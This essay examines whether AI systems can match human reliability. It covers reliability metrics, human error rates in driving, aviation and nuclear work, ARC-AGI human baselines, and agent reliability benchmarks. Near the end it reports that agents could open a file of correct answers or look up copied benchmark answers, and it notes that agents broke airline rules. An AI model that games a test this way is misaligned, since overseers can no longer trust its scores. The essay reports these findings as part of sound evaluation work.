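# Whether AI systems can match human reliability on tasks that need context and physical understanding

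## What is being compared

People drive, cook, carry loads and give advice with few serious failures, partly because they notice what a situation requires and predict what objects will do. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now attempt much of the same work. Most of the capable ones use neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Whether such systems can become as reliable as people at this work is partly a question of measurement and partly of what the human brain shows about what machines can do.

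Events in late 2026 seem to offer evidence on both sides. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then the most famous open conjecture about prime numbers. Human experts have unpacked the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step, and it passed several independent checks, Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. On 9 November, US regulators opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo driverless taxis because cars in the fleet kept passing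 stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo is the largest American operator of driverless taxis, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the field's early safety records promising.

The two kinds of work differ in how often a system must succeed. A search for a proof can fail a thousand times with little harm, because the checker rejects the failures and one success is enough. Driving mistakes can't be filtered out this way, so a passenger needs the car to succeed every time. Suppose a system succeeds at half its attempts, each independent of the others. In ten attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times.

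### Accuracy, reliability and nines

Accuracy is the share of test items a system gets right. It describes a fixed set of data, which may be quite unlike what users ask of the system after release, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated runs, changed conditions and rare cases, and how bad its failures are.

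The everyday meaning of "reliability" is a fair guide here. The post *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, starts from the reliable coworker, who consistently gets the same task right, copes when conditions are poor, admits when they are unsure, and makes mistakes that somebody can fix. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the post, finds the same four concerns in the safety practice of aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, and names them consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

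Two systems with the same accuracy can differ on every one of these. For example, two systems might each succeed at 60% of their tasks. If one always solves the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four, its owner can use it for only those six. If the other succeeds at any task six times in ten, its owner can never leave it unsupervised. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, two file-management programs each have 80% accuracy, but one sometimes misnames a folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

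Software engineers have an older and stricter definition, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take from the American National Standards Institute: the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. Anyone who uses it has to specify what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will face, and what conditions it will run under. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of the three is settled for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance the web pages and requests it will encounter. Driving fits the definition better, because a crash is plainly a failure and an operator can measure exposure in miles and specify the roads and weather. This makes driverless cars unusually good evidence, but it is also a reason to be careful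 about applying the lesson from cars to a machine that gives advice.

Many engineers treat the severity of failures as a matter of safety, separate from reliability. In their usage, a machine that breaks down every day but always stops harmlessly is safe and unreliable. The wider sense of reliability covers both how often a system fails and how severe the failures are, because a comparison with people that ignored severity would count a spilled drink and a death as one failure each.

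Each added nine of reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold. Going from 99% success to 99.9% adds one nine, and going to 99.99% adds another.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per million attempts | Chance of 1,000 attempts in a row without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 | 10,000 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 100 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | 99% |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 1 | 99.9% |

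The success rates in the table are within one percentage point of each other, but the failure rates differ by a factor of ten thousand. The last column assumes that failures are independent, but in a fleet they often aren't, because every car runs the same software and one flaw can affect them all. High-stakes work requires the reliability shown in the lower rows, or higher. Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs three to five nines before its unpredictability stops mattering, and American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

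Engineers also use nines to talk about effort. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy recalled a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, after which he thought the product was close. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Neither Karpathy nor Rabanser's team measured the effort, so this is a rule of thumb from people with relevant experience. If it holds, progress will look slower than it is on any chart of accuracy, because the fourth nine takes as much work as the second but raises accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage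 point.

### The average case and the worst case

Average-case performance is a system's success rate across all the cases it handles, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Worst-case performance is how well the system does on the cases it handles worst, however rare.

A hypothetical driving system shows how much the two can differ. It handles ordinary scenes correctly 99.9% of the time, and scenes with a stopped school bus 90% of the time. If one scene in a hundred contains such a bus, the system scores 99.8% overall, or about two failures per thousand scenes, and the weakness hardly shows. If the same car drives past a school in the afternoon, where one scene in five contains a stopped bus, the score drops to 97.9%, or about 21 failures per thousand, even though the software hasn't changed. Reliability engineers call the mix of demands on a system its operational profile, and a failure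 rate is incomplete without one.

Differences in severity widen the gap between the average and the worst case. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, so the mean is a poor measure of the danger. A system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately.

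### Context and physical understanding

Context means the facts of a situation that bear on the right action, including those nobody states. A woman asks her son to fetch a parcel from the neighbours. He finds the family in black on the doorstep and a hearse in the road, and he comes home without ringing the bell. Nothing in the request mentioned a funeral, and the request was perfectly clear. (Engineers who build language models also use "context" for the text they feed into the model, which is a different thing. The hearse may well be missing from that text.)

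Physical understanding is the ability to judge what objects can do and predict what they will do, without solving equations. Someone packing a paper shopping bag puts the tins at the bottom and the eggs on top, and supports the bag from below if it is wet. Most people who do this could not calculate the load at which wet paper tears.

Much ordinary work requires context and physical understanding at the same time. A good driver treats a stopped school bus both as an obstacle with a known shape and as a sign that a child may step out from behind it. An AI system might fail because it did not consider the chance that a child was there, or because it misjudged how soon a running child would reach the lane. The two failures look alike to a bystander, but they call for different tests and probably different repairs.

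### The machines

A neural network is a program made of many simple units in layers, each of which combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large network has billions. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Because no engineer writes down the finished behaviour, people have to test the network to find out what it will do in a given situation, such as at a stopped bus.

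A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and solve problems, and can connect it to a web browser or database so it works as an agent.

A vision-language model takes images or video along with text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a kitchen, it can list what is on the stove or answer a question about which pan is likely to boil over.

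A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, sometimes given an action, such as what a robot's camera would show a second after the gripper closes. It has to predict how a falling glass moves, while a vision-language model can answer a question about the glass in one word. Video generators are similar to world models. Stanford HAI reports that Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 3 simulated buoyancy, among other things, without training on that task.

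Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Results can vary widely between tasks. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, the best model in Stanford HAI's account scored 50.1%. People scored 90.1%, so they still got about one answer in ten wrong.

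A model that passes the "human baseline" on a benchmark has matched people's accuracy on those items. That is real progress, but it leaves most questions about reliability open. On a test of 165 tasks, the size of one set that Rabanser and colleagues used, a single failure changes the score by 0.6 percentage points, so one run cannot distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.99%. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark after other researchers found errors in them.

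### Three separate questions

Arguments about machine reliability often go wrong because the people in them are answering different questions.

One question is whether a particular machine is currently as reliable as a person. Answering it requires counting how often the machine and people fail at the same task under the same conditions. The answer holds for that task and may be the opposite for another.

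Whether a machine could be that reliable in principle is a separate question. Current failures can't settle it, because they may be due to current designs. The usual argument that a machine could is that human brains are physical systems and already do these tasks that reliably. Even if that argument is sound, it doesn't show when or how such a machine could be built.

Another question is whether present methods will reach human reliability with larger networks, more data and more computation. For this question, the trend matters more than today's score. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy improved much more. In their post on an earlier round of the same work, they acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in about three years. They don't believe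 progress will follow that line, because they expect each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) to be as hard to gain as the last. Readers who doubt that rule of thumb have reason to be more hopeful.

These are easy to confuse. Someone who sees a robotaxi pass a school bus and concludes that neural networks can never drive is using evidence about the present to decide what is possible. The opposite mistake is to assume that because brains can do a task, the next model will too, which ignores everything engineers would have to do first.

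To judge a particular case, an evaluator first chooses a human standard, which is the failure rate of a stated group of people under stated conditions, and measures the machine's reliability against it. The evaluator then tests whether the machine takes context into account and can predict physical events, and looks at how cars and robots have done in actual use. The next step is to ask what people have that the machine may lack, and to estimate how much of the gap more computation and data will close. The last step is to decide how much the reliability of people proves about what machines can do.

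## Choosing the human standard

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. Police and hospital records give a fairly good count of fatal crashes, but nobody records how many chances to crash a driver has in a mile.

In the much-discussed *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (alyssavance, 2022) estimated how reliable human drivers are. She started from about one traffic death per 100 million miles in the United States and assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which gives one fatal error in ten billion decisions. She compared this with text-generating models from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which were about 99.997% reliable, and put the gap at around five orders of magnitude. She thought this gap explained why self-driving cars had progressed so slowly, since researchers were judging models by the average case and a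 car has to match people's worst case.

Vance made similar calculations for other activities and gave the results as percentages. Three of these percentages have one nine too many. A failure rate of one in ten billion is a success rate of 99.99999999%, which has ten nines.

| Activity | What Vance counted or assumed | Failure rate | Printed success rate | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 death per 100 million miles, 100 decisions per mile | 1 in 10 billion | 99.999999999% | 99.99999999% |
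| Commercial flying | a handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights, 100 chances per flight | 1 in 1 billion | 99.99999999% | 99.9999999% |
| Military shooting | 10 accidental deaths per billion rounds | 1 in 100 million | 99.9999999% | 99.999999% |
| Civilian shooting | 500 accidental deaths per 10 billion rounds | 1 in 20 million | 99.999995% | the same |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations, 200 chances per operation | 1 in 60 million | 99.999998% | the same |
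| Serving at McDonald's | about 10 racist incidents a year, 70 million customers a day | 1 in 2.5 billion | 99.99999996% | the same |

The slips don't affect her comparison with the language models, because the ratios are right. But the slips are a good reason to rely on the ratios and ignore the figures written as strings of nines.

The death rate she used was a round number, and the actual rate has fallen since. It was 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, the year she wrote, and a projected 1.10 in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a newer figure of 1.02 for January to June 2026. That figure is a little low as a guide to the full year, since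 the second half of every year from 2014 to 2025 had more deaths per mile than the first. The full-year 2025 rate, one death per 91 million miles, is therefore the safer basis.

| Assumed decisions per mile | Fatal errors per decision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 91 million | 99.9999989% |
| 100 | 1 in 9.1 billion | 99.999999989% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 91 billion | 99.9999999989% |

Three years of falling death rates improved the result by less than a tenth of a nine, but assuming 1,000 decisions per mile instead of one improves it by three nines. No fact about driving is a reason to choose one assumption over the other.

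Vance called her figures rough but was confident that people would prove many orders of magnitude more reliable under any calculation. Even at one decision per mile, the human failure rate is about 2,700 times lower than that of the language models. But this comparison counts a bad piece of text as a failure for the language models and only a death as a failure for drivers. If Redwood had also counted only deaths, its models would presumably have had no failures.

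### Errors that come to nothing

Readers of Vance's post objected most to the word "decision". A commenter called ArthurB pointed out that drivers make many more than 100 decisions per mile, and that most of the bad ones aren't life-or-death because another decision can correct them. A driver who drifts towards the kerb, for example, can steer back. One in ten billion is therefore the chance that a decision goes wrong and isn't corrected, which is far lower than the chance that it goes wrong.

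Engineers prevent some driving errors and limit the harm from others. Another commenter, romeostevensit, recalled tests in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because a joystick makes it easier to give an extreme input by accident. He gave no source for the tests, but crash barriers and wide lanes also make drivers' mistakes less dangerous. Ambulance crews reduce the harm further. NHTSA supports programmes that let them give transfusions before a patient reaches hospital, and cites research in which this cut deaths among trauma patients with severe bleeding by 37%. If every ambulance carried blood, Vance's estimate of human reliability would rise even if nobody drove better.

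The death rate also depends on which deaths are counted. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council (NSC), puts the rate for that half-year at 1.12, a tenth higher than NHTSA's figure. The NSC includes deaths off public roads and deaths up to a year after the crash, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road.

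The commenter Bucky noticed a selection effect as well. If people were bad at a dangerous task, it would not exist, or it would exist in a form that tolerated more mistakes. A list of dangerous things that people routinely do will therefore make people look dependable. Another commenter, dadadarren, raised a related and more worrying problem for the use of machines. People have arranged their jobs over time around the mistakes that people make, so the safeguards may all be in the wrong place for a machine that makes different mistakes, even at the same rate.

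The essayist Gwern Branwen asked in a comment why the shooting figures left out suicides and murders, which are bad outcomes too. Vance replied that deliberate harm is more like misalignment (an AI system pursuing the wrong goal) than error. That distinction seems fair, provided that whoever counts the AI system's failures also separates misalignment from error.

### Error rates per action

Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates how often people get single actions wrong. It developed largely around nuclear power stations, where analysts needed failure probabilities for operators as well as for pumps and valves. Its classic method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst breaks a job into steps, looks up an error probability for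 each step, adjusts it for stress and experience, and estimates the chance that somebody notices the error in time.

Typical human error rates lie between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of misreading a digital display at about one in a thousand and an analogue meter at about three in a thousand. A person working through a long written procedure skips any given step about three times in a thousand when ticking off the steps, and about once in a hundred otherwise. Someone who checks another person's routine work against written instructions misses about one error in ten.

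Jeremy Williams's Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), from the mid-1980s, is quicker to use. The analyst picks the closest match from a few generic tasks and raises its error probability for each condition that makes mistakes more likely. A familiar, well-designed task starts at 0.0004 if a motivated expert does it with time to correct mistakes. A routine task done quickly starts at 0.02, and a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension starts at 0.16. A shortage of time can multiply these probabilities by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of that effect applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability for the routine task rises from 0.02 to 0.1.

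Many of these numbers rest on expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann thought theirs could be too high or too low by a factor of three or more. That uncertainty is much smaller than the gap between these numbers and Vance's. The careful expert in HEART has between three and four nines of reliability, and people have one or two on most of the other tasks.

Airlines have observed the same thing in real work. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on an ordinary flight and records every error and how the crew responded, with a promise that nobody will be punished. Robert Helmreich's group at the University of Texas, which developed the method, reported averages of roughly one to two and a half errors per flight at three airlines in the late 1990s. Ashleigh Merritt and James Klinect later examined an archive of more than 4,000 flights and found at least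 one error on about four flights in five. The crews missed or did not respond to nearly half of the errors. Even so, only about a quarter of all the errors led to a further error or put the aircraft in a state the crew did not want, such as the wrong speed or altitude, so many errors did no harm even though the crew did nothing about them.

One commenter on Vance's post said he had read that pilots make an error every six minutes, which would be 20 on a two-hour flight. He gave no source, and that rate is about ten times what the observers recorded. The figures may differ because observers used different thresholds for which slips were too small to record.

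At two errors per flight, Vance's 40 million flights a year would contain 80 million errors. If her "handful" of fatal crashes is four, one error in 20 million ends in a fatal crash.

### How frequent slips and rare disasters coexist

An error kills only if several other things also go wrong, and multiplying a few modest probabilities soon gives a tiny one. Take an imaginary driver who has a lapse once every ten miles. He corrects 99 lapses in 100 before they matter. When he doesn't, there is somebody in the way one time in 100. The other person swerves or the brakes bite in nine of ten such cases, and one collision in 100 is fatal. The chance of a death in any one mile is then

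0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00000001,

or one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the real American rate. The inputs are invented, but they show that the rate doesn't require anything superhuman. No safeguard in the chain works more than 99% of the time, and the driver himself has a lapse on every long trip.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, but one cause often weakens several of them. Suppose that when drunk, the same driver has five times as many lapses and corrects only 90 in 100 instead of 99. The share he fails to correct is ten times as high, so he is 50 times as likely to kill someone, even if everything else stays the same.

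Colleagues can also fail together. Swain and Guttmann defined five levels of dependence between people, from zero to complete. At their "high" level, if one person has made an error, the chance that a second person also fails is (1 + N) / 2, where N is the second person's usual error rate. Two people who are each wrong once in 100 times will both be wrong once in 10,000 times if their errors are independent, but about once in 200 times if dependence is high. Two copies of the same neural network checking each other's work are probably closer to high dependence.

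An AI agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right is about as accurate per step as an operator reading a digital display, but whether it is as safe depends on what happens after an error. The operator may notice that the reading makes no sense and look again. If the agent carries on regardless, it will need a much lower error rate to do as little harm. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter on the post, thought that this sort of caution explained most of human reliability. He wrote that people may well be worse than neural networks at labelling an image in under a second, but that drivers slow down when they see something puzzling ahead.

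### Which people, and with what help

ArthurB thought a self-driving car should be compared with a rested driver who is watching the road, because the national death rate includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The available figures allow a rough correction for alcohol. According to NSC, 30% of traffic deaths in 2024 involved alcohol, and NHTSA puts that year's death rate at 1.19 per 100 million miles. Removing the alcohol-related deaths lowers the rate to about 0.83. This calculation leaves the miles unchanged because drunk drivers cover relatively few of them.

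The difference between the average driver and the average sober driver is trivial on Vance's scale, about a seventh of a nine, but it decides close comparisons. A car that caused one death per 100 million miles would have been safer than the average American driver in 2024 but less safe than the average sober one.

Douglas_Knight, replying to ArthurB, argued that the average driver, drunks included, is the right standard if robots are to replace every driver. But they won't replace everyone at once. They may first replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober. If robotaxis are cheap enough, they may also draw drunk and tired people out of their own cars, and then the standard is a good deal lower. It seems right to me that anyone deciding whether to deploy a machine should compare it with whoever would otherwise do the job.

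Where people drive affects the human standard even more than whether they drink. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, Mississippi had 1.60 traffic deaths per 100 million miles and Minnesota had 0.47. The two states differ in their roads, speeds and hospitals, so few people would attribute the whole gap to driving skill. A fair standard uses human driving on the same kind of roads the machine drove on, which is why the better crash benchmarks for robotaxis use human crashes from the cities where the robotaxis operate.

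Human reliability also depends on experience. Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists* notes that young drivers have more than their share of fatal crashes involving speeding. In THERP, a heavy workload doubles a skilled worker's error probability on a step-by-step task and quadruples a novice's. An expert standard makes sense for surgery, because novices aren't allowed to operate. The general public is the natural control group for questions anyone might face, such as the trick question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

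The hardest choice is how much help to allow the humans. A commenter called Unnamed objected to Vance's surgery figure because surgery used to be much deadlier. Surgeons' brains haven't changed, Unnamed argued, so the improvement came from better tools, procedures and training. JBlack answered that this makes no difference to a hospital. If people can use those aids and a machine can't, the people are still more reliable, and the hospital should keep them. JBlack is right about the hospital's choice, because it should compare a surgeon and a machine as they would actually work, with the team and the checklists. Unnamed is right if the question is what a brain can do unaided. Anyone asking that has to exclude the help, which may remove most of the nines. By Swain and Guttmann's figures, one independent checker who catches nine errors in ten adds a whole nine.

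### A panel read as an average

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles used to test both people and machines, and people have long been confused about the human score. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after an unstated change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, lists a human score of 100% on its leaderboard.

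In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain that the human score of 100% means at least two people solved each task within two attempts. No individual scored 100%. The ARC Prize foundation brought 407 members of the public to a conference room for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. It tested far more tasks than it needed, then dropped the evaluation tasks that fewer than two people had solved, which guaranteed a score of 100% on the rest.

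The figures for individuals are much lower and vary with what goes into the average. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives 60%, and the test's public code repository, *ARC-AGI-2*, gives 66%. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues for 53% or less on the leaderboard's 120 hidden tasks.

| Human score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved |
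| 75% | Success rate on the final tasks, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Share of all attempts at the final tasks' test grids that succeeded |
| 62% | The same share, with the discarded tasks included |
| 53% or less | The forum post's estimate for the leaderboard's hidden tasks |

Whether current AI systems match humans depends on which human standard is chosen. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the competition's winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that another entry reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and a twelve-hour limit. Both scores fall short of the panel's but are far above the average person's, whichever of the other figures is used.

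A panel can score close to 100% even when its members are mediocre. If ten people each have an independent 53% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.4%. If each has only a 30% chance, it is still 85%. A larger panel would score higher still. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) make this point in *H-ARC* about the first version of the test, in which 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of about ten online volunteers. They took the result as evidence that human intelligence can in principle solve any ARC task. A panel's score is good evidence for that, but it is weak evidence of how reliable any one person is. It also relies on an examiner who knows which of the ten answers is right, whereas ten colleagues without the answer key would have to work that out among themselves.

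The low figures also have problems. The 53% comes from dividing about 4.8 successful people per task by nine who tried. Chollet and colleagues say only that between two and ten people attempted each task, and an average of seven would give 69%. They also counted looking at a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked briefly and skipped it was counted as failing. The pay encouraged skipping, as the forum post points out, because participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they did best to leave the hard tasks. A patient person who cared about the answer would probably score higher than any of these averages.

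For the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation changed its standard. The puzzles are now small games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation first compared machines with the second-best human on each level, then switched to the median player, partly because a lucky run could set the standard. It still describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. In its published data for 25 of the games, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

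Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's standard set-up, which exists to compare companies' models on equal terms, and 100% with an adapter that let it carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the run with the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with a person.

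## Measuring how reliable the machine is

Most published benchmark scores come from one attempt at each task. A score of 80% on such a test doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same tasks again, or if they were worded differently. To compare a machine with a human standard, an evaluator has to run the tasks repeatedly, vary the conditions, and calculate the lowest failure rate that the number of trials can support.

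### Several tries at the same task

Repeated runs give two scores that can differ enormously. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds on at least one of k tries at a task. Pass^k is the chance that it succeeds on all k of them. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator calculates these for each task and then averages them across tasks. The order matters, as the earlier example of two agents with 60% accuracy shows.

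| | Always solves the same six in ten | 60% chance at every task |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on a single try | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds on at least one of five tries | 60% | 99% |
| Succeeds on all five tries | 60% | 8% |

An evaluator who knew only the overall 60% and put it into the formulas would get the right-hand column for both agents.

Real tests have few runs per task, so evaluators count combinations of runs. If an agent succeeds on three runs out of five, there are ten ways to pick two of the five. Three of those pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. One pair contains two failures and the other nine contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. Squaring the 60% success rate would put pass^2 at 36%, and with samples this small, squaring gives too high an estimate on average.

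The right score depends on whether something can identify the successful attempts. A proof checker can, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is a fair score for a system that searches for proofs. An airline's AI agent gets one attempt at each customer's refund request, and the airline handles such requests all day, so it needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

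### Twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues combined repeated runs with deliberate disturbances and divided their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics. Each metric ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
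| | Action order | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost and time are from run to run |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | How much accuracy survives a change of data formats and tool settings |
| | Wording | How much accuracy survives a rephrased instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
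| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | How small the squared gap between confidence and outcome is |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing, so its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

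Outcome consistency is calculated as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric measures only repeatability. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the least accurate agent on GAIA, one of the study's two benchmarks, answered 12.9% of the questions correctly but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, level with the best.

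An earlier version of the formula wrongly gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored no better than one that succeeded three times in five. Four readers independently spotted the error, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, explains the correction. The team's post on the preprint gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which is therefore out of date. The corrected scores on GAIA run from 0.58 to 0.84.

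Even the corrected scores are slightly too high. With five runs per task, an agent whose successes were pure coin flips would average 0.2, because some tasks would come out four to one or five to zero by luck. The team reasonably chose to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate what further runs would do, but this means a score of 0.6 is not three-fifths of the way from chance to perfection.

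Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They leave safety out of the average.

### What fifteen models scored

GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and an answer is correct only if it matches the answer key. In τ-bench, the agent works at a simulated airline service desk. It talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings or issues refunds, and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Discarding the tasks with known errors left 26.

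The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each attempted every task five times. The team turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where possible, but outcomes still varied, which it attributes to factors such as hardware rounding and server load. In further runs, the team made a fifth of the tool calls fail, changed date formats and field names, or used paraphrases, written by another model, that contained typos and abbreviations. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

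Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Comparing successive releases is more informative. The figures below come from Princeton University's *Provider* for Google's models, and from its *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* for OpenAI's.

| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
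|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

The GAIA results are good evidence for the team's conclusion that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Gemini's errors fell by half between the two releases, while its shortfall from perfect reliability fell by about a fifth. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The evidence is weaker on τ-bench, where errors fell by about half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 and the shortfall in reliability fell by about two-fifths. The reliability score appears to improve slowly partly because it starts high. Even the least accurate model, which failed at five tasks in six, scored 0.69, which left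 little room for improvement.

Progress also differed between the dimensions. Most models handled failing tools and altered formats well, but not altered wording. Wording scores on GAIA ranged from 1.00 down to 0.66, so one agent lost about a third of its accuracy when the same request was reworded. Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior can vary more between runs.

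Newer models are better calibrated, but the confidence many of them report still doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. On GAIA, the discrimination score of Google's small model fell from 0.77 in version 2.5 to 0.57 in version 3.5. On τ-bench, version 3.5 scored 0.52, barely better than chance. That score rests on about 25 failed runs, so it could easily have been somewhat higher or lower.

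Newer models also break fewer rules. According to figures in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, broke at least one rule in 64% of its airline tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The overall score excludes safety, so the main finding of small gains doesn't reflect this improvement.

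### Doubts about the scores

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base for claims about agents in general. Both consist of office work on a computer, and neither requires an agent to predict what a physical object will do.

The scores also depend on the software around the model, often called the scaffold, which gives it tools and passes its answers back. The team used one scaffold per benchmark. When it checked the GAIA scaffold, it found that agents could open a file containing the right answers or look them up on websites that had copied the benchmark. It also found that every task with a spreadsheet failed because the scaffold lacked a piece of code. Until the team fixed these faults, readers of the scores would have credited the model with the copied answers and blamed it for the spreadsheet failures. On a different benchmark, which tests whether agents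 can reproduce the results of published research, the same group found that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with another company-built scaffold, and Princeton University's *HAL* now lists that benchmark as solved. A better scaffold might therefore raise a low reliability score without any change to the model.

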